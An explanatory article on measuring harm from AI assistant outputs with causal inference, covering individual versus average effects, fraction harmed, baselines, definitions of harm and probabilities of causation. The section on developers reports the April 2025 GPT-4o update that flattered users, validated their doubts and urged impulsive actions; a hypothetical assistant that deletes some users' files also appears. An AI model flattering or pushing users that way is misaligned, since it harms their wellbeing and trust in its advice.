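# Measuring the harm of AI assistant outputs: individual users and population averages

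## How can an output be harmless on average and still harm some users?

Measuring the harm of an AI assistant's output means comparing how people fare after the output with how they would have fared without it. An output is whatever the assistant returns to a user in a given context: an answer, a refusal, or an action such as placing an order. Developers and researchers mostly compare groups, giving some users a new version of the assistant, leaving others with the old one, and comparing the averages. Gains offset losses in an average, so the average can be good even when a sizeable number of users end up worse off. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of actions, provides tools for distinguishing average effects from harm to individuals. Many of its standard examples are medical.

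### One hundred users and two outputs

Suppose 100 people ask an assistant whether to stop taking a medicine that makes them feel unwell. The assistant can refuse to advise, return output A, or return output B. If it refuses, 50 of the people would be fine a month later and 50 would not. After either output, 60 would be fine.

The baseline is what would have happened in place of the output, which here is the refusal. Every statement about an effect needs a baseline because, as Holland (1986) argued in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. A web search or an older model could also serve as the baseline, and the choice can change whether the output counts as harmful.

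Outputs A and B have the same net total, but A helps 10 people and harms nobody, while B helps 30 and harms 20.

| Type of person | After a refusal | After the output | Number under output A | Number under output B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine either way | fine | fine | 50 | 30 |
| Helped | not fine | fine | 10 | 30 |
| Harmed | fine | not fine | 0 | 20 |
| Not fine either way | not fine | not fine | 40 | 20 |

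In both columns, 50 people are fine after a refusal ("fine either way" plus "harmed") and 60 are fine after the output ("fine either way" plus "helped").

The fourfold classification is standard, though its labels vary. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) calls the four types immune, helped, hurt and doomed. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2026) calls them always survivors, responders, harmed and never survivors.

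The table is based on potential outcomes. A potential outcome is the result a person would have under a given output, whether or not they received that output. Y(1) is a person's result under the output and Y(0) is the same person's result under the baseline, where 1 means fine and 0 means not fine. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which is +1 for someone the output helps, −1 for someone it harms, and 0 for everyone else.

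The average effect is the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0) over the population. For both outputs, this is 0.60 − 0.50, a benefit of 10 percentage points. A difference of averages equals the average of the differences, so averaging the individual effects gives the same result: (10 − 0)/100 for output A and (30 − 20)/100 for output B.

The fraction harmed is the share of people whose outcome is worse under the output than it would have been under the baseline. It is zero for output A and 20% for output B. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) calls this the fraction negatively affected and defines it, for binary outcomes, as the probability that Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0. Kallus objects to calling a change harmless because its average effect is zero. In his smallest counterexample, the population is split evenly among the four types, so the average effect is zero but a quarter of the people are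 worse off.

Hernán and Robins make the same point with a family of 20 Greek gods, each of whom might receive a heart transplant. Ten would die if they all had the transplant and ten would die if none did, so it has no effect on average. Yet it would kill six who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give an example closer to outputs A and B, with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% recover in total. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. The recovery rate is the same, but half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it, so it harms 10% of all patients. Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically favour the treatment that never harms.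 They present this as a shared intuition and cite no survey, though probably few doctors would choose otherwise.

Averaging over smaller groups can sometimes reveal the harm, but not always. The conditional average effect is the average effect among people who share recorded traits, such as age or experience with the medicine. Suppose 50 of the 100 users are new to the medicine, and all 20 people harmed by output B are among them, while all 30 people it helps are long-term patients. The conditional average effect is then −40 points for the new patients and +60 for the others, and a developer could send the new patients a refusal. But if each group instead contains 15 people whom output B helps and 10 whom it harms, the conditional average effect is +10 points in both groups. It would also be +10 if the output helped 5 people in each group and harmed nobody, so these averages don't reveal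 that a fifth of each group is worse off.

Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Path-specific harm decomposition* that a conditional average effect is still a comparison of two means, only within a smaller group. Koch and Imai cite a case from Mueller and Pearl in which a treatment has the same average effect on men and women, yet is safe for the women and harmful for the men. An ordinary A/B test, which shows randomly chosen users two versions of a product and compares the averages, would miss this difference.

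### What a randomised trial recovers

Nobody can fill in the table above by watching users, because when a person receives output B, what would have happened after a refusal stays unknown. Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. It is impossible to observe both potential outcomes for the same unit, so the effect on that unit can't be observed either. In his example, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, and nobody can observe the test score the child would have had that same year under the standard programme.

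Holland allowed for cases where the problem seems to go away. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off will feel sure of knowing both outcomes, but that confidence rests on the assumption that the room behaves the same way each time and that earlier flicks don't affect later ones. An assistant comes close to the light switch in this respect, since a developer can send the same prompt to the same model again and get a refusal one time and an answer the next. But a user who has read output B and acted on it cannot go back to having seen only a refusal.

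The approach Holland called the statistical solution estimates the average effect instead of the individual effect. Researchers randomly assign users to the output or to the refusal. Because assignment is random, each group represents the whole population, and the share who are fine in each group estimates the share who would be fine if everybody received that option. In the example, the shares are 50% and 60%, and the difference between them is the estimated average effect. Statisticians call this effect identified, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions determine its value.

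The trial results don't determine the fraction of people harmed. Let h be the number of people the output harms. The 50 people who are fine after a refusal include these h people, so the other 50 − h are fine either way. The 60 who are fine after the output include the same 50 − h, so the other 10 + h are helped by it. The remaining 40 − h are fine in neither case. Every value of h from 0 to 40 fits the trial equally well, so output A (h = 0) and output B (h = 20) would produce the same results.

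The value of h depends on how each person's two possible outcomes pair up, and a trial records only one of them. A larger trial would reduce the sampling error in the 50% and the 60%, but not the uncertainty about h. Statisticians call 0 and 40 the bounds on h, and extra data or assumptions can sometimes narrow the range between them.

Yan and colleagues cite a real trial with the same gap, KEYNOTE-189, in which adding pembrolizumab to chemotherapy improved survival in a form of lung cancer. Severe adverse events occurred in 67.2% of patients in the combination arm and 65.8% in the placebo arm. The difference of 1.4 points is a net figure. Arithmetically, it could mean that the drug caused severe events in 1.4% of patients and prevented none, or that it caused them in 10% and prevented them in 8.6%.

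The table also depends on assumptions, set out by Hernán and Robins, that assistants may not meet. One user's result must not depend on what other users received, which fails if people forward the answer to a family group chat. There must also be a single version of the treatment. Hernán and Robins imagine a patient who would survive a transplant by one surgeon but die under another, so "the effect of a transplant" on that patient has no definite value. The same problem arises when a chatbot words its advice differently each time, so "output B" has to mean a particular text or a set of texts that would all affect a given user in the same way.

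Finally, the four types assume that each person's two outcomes are settled in advance, which the average effect does not require. If instead each of the 100 users has a 50% chance of being fine after a refusal and a 60% chance after the output, the output improves everyone's chances, and it makes much less sense to sort people into helped and harmed.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Questions of association are about what people observe, such as whether users who received an answer fare better than users who received a refusal. They might, simply because they asked easier questions. Questions of intervention are about what would happen if the assistant gave everybody output B, and a randomised trial can answer those. Even a perfect trial can leave open counterfactual questions, which are about how something that has already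 happened would have gone otherwise. An example is whether a user who received output B and is not fine would have been fine after a refusal.

*The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the scheme, uses aspirin to illustrate two kinds of question. Whether aspirin will cure my headache is a question of intervention, and whether aspirin stopped my headache is a counterfactual question. Experiments do not settle the counterfactual question, because nobody can re-run the experiment on the people who took the drug and withhold it this time.

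*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that, for all but a negligible set of possible causal mechanisms, data from one level do not determine the answers to questions at higher levels. The data can still constrain those answers. For example, the trial above rules out an h of 41.

The fraction harmed belongs on the counterfactual level because it depends on the same person's outcomes with and without the output. Yan and colleagues distinguish it from the probability of necessity, another counterfactual quantity, by whether the measure is prospective or retrospective. The fraction harmed is the prospective measure, the share of people an output would leave worse off. The probability of necessity covers only people who received the output and already have the bad outcome, and is the share of them who would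 have avoided that outcome without the output.

### Harm to the user and harm through the user

Everything so far concerns harm to the user, who is worse off for receiving the output. An assistant can also contribute to harm through the user, when someone uses its help to harm others. These two kinds of harm need to be analyzed separately, partly because the labels in the table mean something different in the second case. Someone who can commit fraud only with the assistant's help belongs in the "helped" row, but the loss falls on a victim who never saw the output.

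Other fields make a similar distinction. Koch and Imai discuss a judge who must release an arrested person, impose supervision, or order detention. The decision harms the public if it leads to a crime, and it harms the arrested person if it imposes unnecessary supervision or detention.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 separates malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. In malicious use, harm reaches others through the user. Malfunctions can harm the user or bystanders. Harm can also reach others through the user without malice, such as when a well-meaning user passes an assistant's bad medical advice on to a child.

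Harm to the user is the subject of questions about when an output counts as having harmed someone, which users fare worse, and whether a chatbot caused a particular person's injury. Questions about how to limit individual harm, and whether decisions should depend on it when nobody can observe it, are also mostly about harm to the user. Uplift evaluations measure how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. They bear on harm to others through the user when the task is dangerous, and on the user's own welfare when the task is something like looking after one's health.

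An average is fairly informative about harm that users do to others. If 60 people in 100 can complete a dangerous task with the assistant and 50 can without it, ten more people can do it. It matters little to potential victims how each person's outcomes with and without the assistant pair up, unless the newly capable people are also more likely to act. The pairing matters a great deal for harm to users themselves, because the 20 people whom output B harms gain nothing from the help it gives 30 others.

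### Developers, regulators and injured users

Developers base release decisions partly on averages. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. Before the launch, the company ran a small A/B test and looked at aggregate measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The users in the test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout, and later wrote of the risks of emotional over-reliance, risky behaviour and harm to mental health. The safety tests that could block a launch had focused mostly on direct harms by malicious users.

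OpenAI did not report how many users were left worse off, so it is unclear whether the episode is a case of output B. Part of the failure was also that the company measured whether people liked the model, not whether it benefited them. Better measures would fix that part, but they would still be averages, and a launch decision based on them cannot distinguish an output like A from an output like B.

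Both outputs would satisfy a rule that a product must not make users worse off on average, but only output A would satisfy a rule that it must not leave any appreciable share of users worse off. A regulator could not apply the second rule from the trial alone, because the two outputs have identical trial results. Kallus treats this as a matter of fairness, since judging a policy by average welfare can overlook the welfare of particular people.

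An injured user's question is whether the output caused their own injury. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* says that a civil court counts a defendant's action as the cause of an injury if it is more likely than not that the injury would not have occurred without that action. Under each of outputs A and B, 40 people received the output and are not fine. None of the 40 under A would have been fine after a refusal, but 20 of the 40 under B would have been. A claimant with only the trial as evidence could not show which of these two groups they belong to.

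## When does an output count as having harmed someone?

The row labelled "harmed" in the table of outputs A and B uses a definition that philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account. An action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. Richens and colleagues describe this as the most widely accepted definition of harm, but it has well-known counterexamples. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley, who called attempts to define harm "a mess" and wanted to replace the concept altogether. Two of the problems he raised seemed very serious to him. The account counts failures to help as harms, and it misses harms that would have happened anyway.

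In the standard example of a failure to help, Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so on the simple account Alice has harmed him, which few people would accept. If Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, however, it seems right to say that she harmed him. An assistant's refusals raise the same problem. A user who would have fared better with an answer may think that the refusal harmed her, or only that it failed to help, depending on whether she was entitled to an answer. Richens and colleagues and Beckers and colleagues both address this by adding a default to the definition of harm, but they use different kinds of default.

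### Harm relative to a default action

Richens and colleagues turned the comparative account into a formula that also measures the size of a harm. It needs a default action, which serves as the baseline, and a utility U, which is a number for how good an outcome is for the user. If the assistant took action a in context x and outcome y followed, the harm compared with the default action ā is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y\* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

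The sum runs over every outcome y\* that could have followed the default action. The first factor is the probability that y\* would have followed, given what actually happened. The second is how much better off the user would have been under y\*, or zero if she would have been no better off.

Suppose an output left a user with a utility of 4. If the assistant had refused, she would have had a 30% chance of 10 and a 70% chance of 1. The harm is 0.3 × (10 − 4) = 1.8. The 70% chance that the output helped her does not reduce the harm, but counts toward a separate measure of benefit, which is 0.7 × (4 − 1) = 2.1.

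An action's expected harm is the average of h over its possible outcomes, and it can be calculated before anyone takes the action. If outcomes are only fine or not fine, with utilities of 1 and 0, the expected harm equals the fraction of people harmed. With graded outcomes, it also reflects how much each person loses. The formula uses the user's own utility, so measuring harm that a user does to someone else would require the victim's utility.

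Richens and colleagues then prove that the difference in expected utility between an action and the default is the expected benefit minus the expected harm:

E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x]

If a person gains d from the action, where d may be negative, the benefit is max{0, d} and the harm is max{0, −d}. Benefit minus harm is always d, and averaging over people proves the theorem. Outputs A and B have the same difference between benefit and harm, so anyone who cares only about expected utility will be indifferent between them and would accept any amount of extra harm that came with an equal amount of extra benefit.

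Richens and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that manages Alice's investment. If the assistant leaves the investment alone, her return averages $100, with a standard deviation of $100. It could also multiply her stake by up to 20, or make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain. In a bad market where Alice would have lost $100, a stake 20 times larger loses her $2,000, so the assistant has harmed her by $1,900. With the trade she loses $90 and the harm is zero, because she would have lost more without it. A rule that penalises the variance of her returns doesn't distinguish between these losses. Richens and colleagues calculate that an assistant following such a rule would never make the $10 trade, whatever the size of the penalty.

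The formula also distinguishes between the two treatments described earlier, giving expected harms of 0 and 0.1 compared with no treatment. The 0.1 depends on a model of why patients respond differently, in which an allergy makes one of the treatments fatal to 20% of patients and is unrelated to whether a patient would recover untreated. With the same recovery rates, the harm would be 0 if only patients who would have died anyway had the allergy, and 0.2 if only patients who would have recovered untreated had it.

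Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, apply the same definition to the harm an AI system itself expects from a decision, compared with a baseline decision. They conclude that an observer who sees only the system's behaviour can infer this expected harm approximately at best, even if the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

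Suppose a user asks an assistant whether she can stop her medicine overnight. The assistant says yes, she stops, and she falls ill. If it had refused, she would have asked on a forum, received the same bad advice and fallen just as ill. She would have been no better off without the output, so on the counterfactual comparative account it did not harm her. The formula above gives the same answer, because her utility is the same in both cases.

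This seems wrong to many people. A thief who robs Bob a moment before another thief would have done so has still harmed him.

Beckers and colleagues avoid the problem by using a fuller test of causation. Under the ordinary "but-for" test, an action causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Their test lets an investigator change the action while holding some other facts as they actually were. In this case, the user never read the forum. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and replaces the output with a refusal, the user keeps taking her medicine and stays well, so the output caused her illness.

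Their definition of harm has two main conditions:

- The outcome is worse for the person than a default utility, a level of well-being that serves as the reference point in that situation.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

If the default is that the user stays well, both conditions hold and the output harmed her. Alice does not harm Bob by keeping her golf clubs, because his default is to have none.

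Beckers and colleagues also define strict harm, which requires that the alternative would not actually have led to something worse. If the forum's advice would have made the user even more ill, the output harmed her but did not strictly harm her. In their example, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence and injures the driver, Bob, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him more severely. The manufacturer can accept that the car harmed Bob but deny that it strictly harmed him. Bob argues that the car could have alerted him and that he would then have steered clear. If he is right, and alerting him counts as an option, the car strictly harmed him.

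Richens and colleagues deal with the problem by distinguishing two measures. Total harm counts everything that an action causes or prevents, while path-specific harm counts only the effects that follow chosen routes from the action to the outcome. The output gave the user bad advice and also kept her away from the forum. The total harm is zero, but if we leave out the output's effect on the forum visit, the path-specific harm is the whole difference between illness and health.

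They argue that each measure suits different questions, using two stories with the same causal structure. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which prevents a more skilful thief from taking $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from a captor who is about to torture him to death. Intuitively, the thief harmed Bob and Alice did not, but a formula based only on causal structure must give the same result for both cases.

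Beckers and colleagues object that choosing the routes gives an analyst too much freedom to tailor the result. Richens and colleagues give a counterexample to Beckers and colleagues' own definition, in which a soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. The first sniper will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does nothing. The officer does nothing and the soldier dies. The first sniper did not fire, and if that fact is held fixed, a rescue would have saved the soldier. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the officer therefore harmed him, even though he would have died whatever the officer did.

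Total harm seems the more useful measure for a developer deciding whether to release an output, because a refusal would not have reduced the harm to the user with the forum. A trial also provides evidence about total harm, since users who receive a refusal can still visit the forum. Total harm is less suitable for judging whether the advice itself was harmful. If it were the only measure, every source of a common piece of bad advice could claim to have harmed nobody because the same advice was available elsewhere.

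### One output and four baselines

Someone still has to choose the default, and that choice can change whether an output counts as harmful. Suppose an assistant advises a user to come off her medicine over one week, and she has 10 bad days as a result. Suppose also, unrealistically, that everyone knows how she would have fared otherwise.

| Baseline | What she would have done | Bad days | Verdict on the output |
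|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | stopped overnight | 20 | benefited her by 10 days |
| Web search | found the same one-week plan | 10 | made no difference |
| Last year's model | followed a two-week plan | 7 | harmed her by 3 days |
| Human adviser | followed a pharmacist's one-month plan | 2 | harmed her by 8 days |

The output and her 10 bad days are the same in every row. A developer deciding whether the assistant should answer such questions at all would compare the output with the refusal, or with the web search if users turn to one after a refusal. A developer deciding whether to replace last year's model would compare the output with that model's answer. The pharmacist is a natural baseline if the user would otherwise have seen one or was entitled to advice of that standard.

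Entitlement matters in the medical examples too. Richens and colleagues compare a doctor who fails to give a treatment that the guidelines require with a bystander who also doesn't treat the patient, who dies in both cases. The doctor's omission was harmful because the doctor's default is to give the treatment, while the bystander's default is to do nothing. Beckers and colleagues describe a dispute over an automated system that is more accurate overall than humans at reading brain scans but misses one patient's operable tumour. The family compares the patient's death with what would probably have happened if a human had read the scan. The hospital might reply that using the system is the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant.

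A series of comparisons can form a cycle if each uses last year's model as the baseline, which is an obvious choice for a company that updates its assistant regularly. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show this in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* with three hypothetical options for tuberculosis, ranking six outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes by rank |
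|---|---|
| No treatment | one-sixth of patients get 1, five-sixths get 4 |
| Strong antibiotics | half get 2, half get 5 |
| Weak antibiotics | five-sixths get 3, one-sixth get 6 |

At least half of the patients are better off with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half are better off with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two-thirds are worse off with weak antibiotics than with no treatment. Similarly, a company could approve each update to a model because the update helped at least as many users as it harmed, and end up with a model that leaves most users worse off than the original did.

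The circle arises because this rule counts people and ignores how much each gains or loses. If gains and losses count by size and carry equal weight, then by Richens and colleagues' theorem each comparison is a difference in expected utility, and such comparisons cannot go in a circle. In the tuberculosis example, all three options average 3.5 when the ranks are used as utilities.

### Is the default a moral choice?

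Critics object that a figure such as "20% harmed" has a moral judgement built into it. *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) raises this objection to a mathematical version of "first, do no harm". That version gives more weight to saving a patient by withholding a drug that would kill them than to saving a patient by giving a drug they would die without, because it treats giving the drug as doing something and withholding it as doing nothing.

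In *Quantifying Harm* (2022, extended in 2026), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern make a related objection to choosing no treatment as the default, which is that a doctor who treats nobody would then harm nobody. Similarly, an assistant that refuses every request never harms its users if the baseline is a refusal.

They prefer to compare all the available options at once and, in the example of the two treatments, to take recovery as the default. This gives a harm of 16% for the gentler treatment and 20% for the one that can kill, where Richens and colleagues calculate 0 and 10%. The treatment that can kill is the actual cause of death for all 20% of patients who die after taking it, including those the disease would have killed anyway. The gentler treatment also leaves 20% of patients to die, and 80% of these would have survived with the other treatment, which gives 16%. Richens and colleagues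 object that people would normally call a treatment less effective for such patients, not harmful to them. This seems right about how people talk about medicines, but it does not answer the point about the doctor who treats nobody.

Richens and colleagues answer the broader objection by arguing that ordinary treatment effects need a baseline too. Nobody can say whether a treatment was effective without specifying what to compare it with, and they think the same is true of harm. Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people will disagree about the default, for example over whether a doctor who euthanises a patient in great pain causes harm. They see it as an advantage that their definition makes the disagreement explicit.

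The reply is fair, but harm depends on the baseline more than an average effect does. If output B replaces the refusal as the baseline, the average effect only changes sign, from +10 points to −10. The fraction harmed rises from 20% to 30%, and the people harmed are now those whom output B would have helped. The choice of baseline therefore determines whose losses count as harm. Publishing the fraction harmed under each baseline would show this.

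*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm without a fixed default. When two actions are compared, the people harmed are those who do worse under the action with the better average than under the other. Output B has a better average than the refusal, so it harms the 20% it leaves worse off. Someone still has to decide which actions to compare.

### Harm as a worse average for a group

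Sarvet and Stensrud set out another definition, interventionist harm, which occurs when someone receives an option with lower expected utility than the alternative among people with the same relevant features. These features are recorded before the decision, and investigators know which option does better on average for people who share them. The definition does not depend on what would have happened to the same person under the alternative.

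In the earlier example where output B harms only users new to the medicine, sending it to any new user is an interventionist harm, even though 30 of the 50 would fare the same either way. In the version where new and long-term users both gain on average, no one suffers an interventionist harm, although 20 people are worse off.

A randomised trial can measure interventionist harm directly. Sawant and Stensrud point out that the interventionist definition can also compare any number of options without producing circular rankings. Sarvet and Stensrud argue that it fits medical ethics better when outcomes are uncertain. A doctor who chooses between two treatments with equal average results has met the standard of care, even if the chosen treatment turns out worse for some patients. Statisticians still disagree about which kind of harm should guide medical decisions.

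Interventionist harm is closer to a judgment of the decision than of what happened to the person. It can change when only the records change. If a developer starts recording which users are new to the medicine, an output that previously caused no interventionist harm may then count as harming 50 people. A user who became ill can't use it to find out whether the output left her worse off.

### Adding up harm across people

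Even with an agreed definition of harm to one person, it is not obvious how to combine the harms of many people. The simplest method is to add them up. *Quantifying Harm* describes two policies that each cause one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One policy harms an effectively random selection of people, while the other harms only members of a single identifiable group, such as poor African-Americans. The totals are equal, but Beckers and colleagues expect people to feel quite differently about the two policies.

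One way to represent this, taken from Heidari and colleagues, is to weight the probabilities. Before the random policy takes effect, each of the 100,000 people has a 1% chance of harm. Under the concentrated policy, 1,000 people are certain to be harmed. A planner converts each person's probability into a weight, with certainty counting as 1, and adds the weights. If a 1% chance gets a weight of 0.005, the random policy scores 500 and the concentrated policy scores 1,000. If a 1% chance gets a weight of 0.03, the random policy scores 3,000 and looks worse.

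The result therefore depends on how people treat small risks, and Beckers and colleagues report that people do this inconsistently. People tend to ignore the risk of a fatal accident on an ordinary drive. But after the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, presumably because they overestimated the risk of another attack, and road deaths rose. It is unclear whether a planner should copy these attitudes or correct them.

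In their other proposal, the planner lists in advance the groups that a policy must not harm disproportionately, adds up the individual harms, and adds a penalty if a listed group's average harm exceeds the population average by more than a set margin. Suppose the list includes a group of 2,000 people and the margin is 0.1. If all 1,000 harms fall within the group, its average harm is 0.5, against 0.01 for the population, so the penalty applies. If the harms are spread at random, about 20 fall within the group, its average is also about 0.01, and there is no penalty.

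The size of the penalty, the margin, and the list of groups are also moral choices. People who share a trait that nobody thought to list, such as being new to a medicine, get no protection from the rule. Beckers and colleagues suggest that the list could include every very small set of people, so that the rule would also apply to a policy that sacrifices one person to benefit many.

There is also a practical reason to judge the two policies differently. A developer can send a different output to a known group, but if nothing on record distinguishes the 1,000 people from everyone else, the developer can spare them only by withholding the output from everyone, including the people it helps.

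## What is the probability of necessity, and how far can a trial pin it down?

We usually can't know how one injured user would have fared without the output, but we can still ask how often people in her position would have been fine. In *Probabilities of causation*, Pearl (1999) defined three probabilities that answer versions of this question. Tian and Pearl (2000) worked out what we can learn about them from different kinds of data.

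### Three probabilities of causation

Let X be 1 for people who received the output and 0 for people who received the baseline. Let Y be each person's actual result, with 1 for fine and 0 for not fine, as before.

- The probability of necessity, PN = P(Y(0) = 1 | X = 1, Y = 0), is the chance that someone who received the output and is not fine would have been fine under the baseline.
- The probability of sufficiency, PS = P(Y(1) = 0 | X = 0, Y = 1), is the chance that someone who received the baseline and is fine would not have been fine under the output.
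- The probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS = P(Y(0) = 1, Y(1) = 0), is the chance that a person picked at random would be fine under the baseline and not fine under the output.

The PNS is the same quantity as the fraction harmed. The definitions also work for good outcomes. If "recovered" replaces "not fine", the PNS is the fraction helped.

Output B from the earlier example harms 20 of 100 users, so the PNS is 20%. Forty users are not fine after the output, and 20 of them would have been fine after a refusal, so the PN is 50%. Fifty users are fine after a refusal, and the output would harm 20 of them, so the PS is 40%.

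One equation connects the three. Everyone whom the output would harm has either received it, and is not fine, or has not received it, and is fine. Therefore

PNS = P(X = 1, Y = 0) × PN + P(X = 0, Y = 1) × PS

If a trial gives output B to half the users, 20% of all users receive it and are not fine, while 25% receive the refusal and are fine. By the equation, the fraction harmed is 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.20.

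The PN applies to people who have already been injured, while the fraction harmed applies to everyone, so the two can differ enormously in size. Pearl adapts data on children in southern Utah who lived through fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. Leukaemia killed 30 of 69,160 children with high exposure and 16 of 59,026 with low exposure. If the two groups were otherwise comparable and radiation protected nobody, about 1.6 in every 10,000 children would die with high exposure but survive with low exposure. A family deciding whether to move away would want this figure. On the same assumptions, about 37.5% of the highly exposed children who died of leukaemia would have survived with low exposure, which is the figure a family that had lost a child would want.

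An action can also be sufficient for an outcome without being necessary for it. In another of Pearl's examples, two perfect marksmen fire at a prisoner if and only if a court orders the execution. Both fire and the prisoner dies. The PN of the first marksman's shot is 0, because the second bullet would have killed the prisoner anyway. The PS is 1, because on a day without a court order a single shot would have been enough to kill him.

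The PN is thus a probability version of the but-for test, and it has the same trouble with harm that would have happened anyway, like that of the user who would have found equally bad advice on a forum. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects all women outright. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Intuitively, her gender was the cause, since the bank never looked at her credit score. But the bank would also have rejected a man with her score or a woman with a better one. Urbaniak and colleagues find that, by Pearl's three probabilities, her credit is about as responsible for the rejection as her gender.

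A safeguard can lower the PS without changing the PN. Suppose a pharmacist catches and fixes half of all bad outcomes, at random, whatever the assistant returned. The number of users who are not fine after output B falls from 40 to 20, and 10 of those 20 would have been fine after a refusal, so the PN is still 50%. Pearl proves that the PN stays the same under any safeguard that works independently of how people respond, because an injury that did occur is one the safeguard missed. Such a safeguard therefore makes injuries rarer without weakening the case of anyone who is still injured. The PS, however, drops from 40% to about 13%.

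### Populations that a trial cannot tell apart

Tian and Pearl define a quantity as identified from an experiment if any two causal models that would produce the same experimental results must also give the quantity the same value. One pair of models that produce the same results but give different values therefore proves that the quantity is not identified. Outputs A and B are such a pair, and a third output, C, shows how far apart the values can be.

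| | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine either way | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Helped | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Harmed | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Not fine either way | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Fine after a refusal | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fine after the output | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Fraction harmed (PNS) | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Probability of sufficiency | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Probability of necessity | 0% | 50% | 100% |

A randomised trial estimates only the two rows that are the same for all three outputs, so it cannot distinguish a PN of 0% from a PN of 100%.

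Pearl makes the same argument with a coin. Someone bets on heads without looking and wins a dollar. If the payout depends on whether the guess was right, the coin must have landed heads, a bet on tails would have lost, and the PN of the bet is 1. Now suppose the bookmaker ignores the bet and pays out whenever the coin lands heads. A bet on tails would also have won, so the PN is 0. In both games people win half the time whichever way they bet, so they can't tell which game they are playing by experimenting with bets and would have to find out how the bookmaker decides when to pay.

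Training a neural network on the trial data doesn't help either. The network could estimate what would have happened to each user after a refusal, but many mechanisms fit the same data equally well, and as Urbaniak and colleagues point out, a more flexible model does not change that. The choice between output A and output C would come from assumptions built into the model.

### The range for the fraction harmed

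The trial rules out some values. Let p₀ be the share of people who are fine without the output, p₁ the share who are fine with it, and h the fraction harmed.

The people harmed are all fine without the output, so h cannot exceed p₀. They are also all not fine with it, so h cannot exceed 1 − p₁. For a lower limit, consider the p₀ who are fine without the output. At most p₁ of them can also be fine with it, so if p₀ is larger than p₁, the output must harm at least the difference. Together these give

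max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

If 50% of users are fine after a refusal and 60% are fine after the output, the lower bound is 0. The upper bound is 40%, the share who are not fine after the output, because that is smaller than the 50% who are fine after a refusal.

These bounds are sharp, meaning that no one can tighten them using the trial alone. For any h between them, a population exists in which a share of p₀ − h is fine either way, p₁ − p₀ + h is helped, h is harmed and 1 − p₁ − h is not fine either way. These shares are all non-negative, add up to 1 and reproduce both trial results.

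A larger sample makes the estimates of p₀ and p₁ more precise but does not narrow the range, because its width depends only on how common the outcomes are. The width is the smallest of four percentages: the shares who are fine and not fine in each group. Here these are 50, 50, 60 and 40, so the range is 40 points wide. If nearly everyone is fine in both groups, the range is narrow in absolute terms, but it may still be wide compared with the number of people injured.

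A trial therefore determines the fraction harmed exactly only if one of the four shares is zero. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, take this result from Dawid and Senn, who call a zero share "a most unusual state of affairs". It is probably more common for assistants that take actions than for medicines. If an assistant deletes the files of 1% of the users whose folders it tidies, and nobody loses files when it refuses, then the fraction harmed is 1% and the assistant caused every loss.

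Sarvet and Stensrud also show that a trial's lower bound on counterfactual harm is above zero only when the average effect is harmful. A trial in which the output helps on average therefore cannot prove by itself that the output harmed anyone. Such a trial can rule out harm only in the rare case where a share is zero.

The same reasoning applies to outcomes with several grades and to comparisons among several outputs. Suppose 90% of users would be fine after a refusal, 20% would be mildly ill after following advice from last year's model, and 10% would be seriously ill after following advice from this year's. The share of users for whom all three are true can't exceed the smallest figure, 10%. It must be at least the sum of the three figures minus 200%, which is negative here, so the lower bound is 0.

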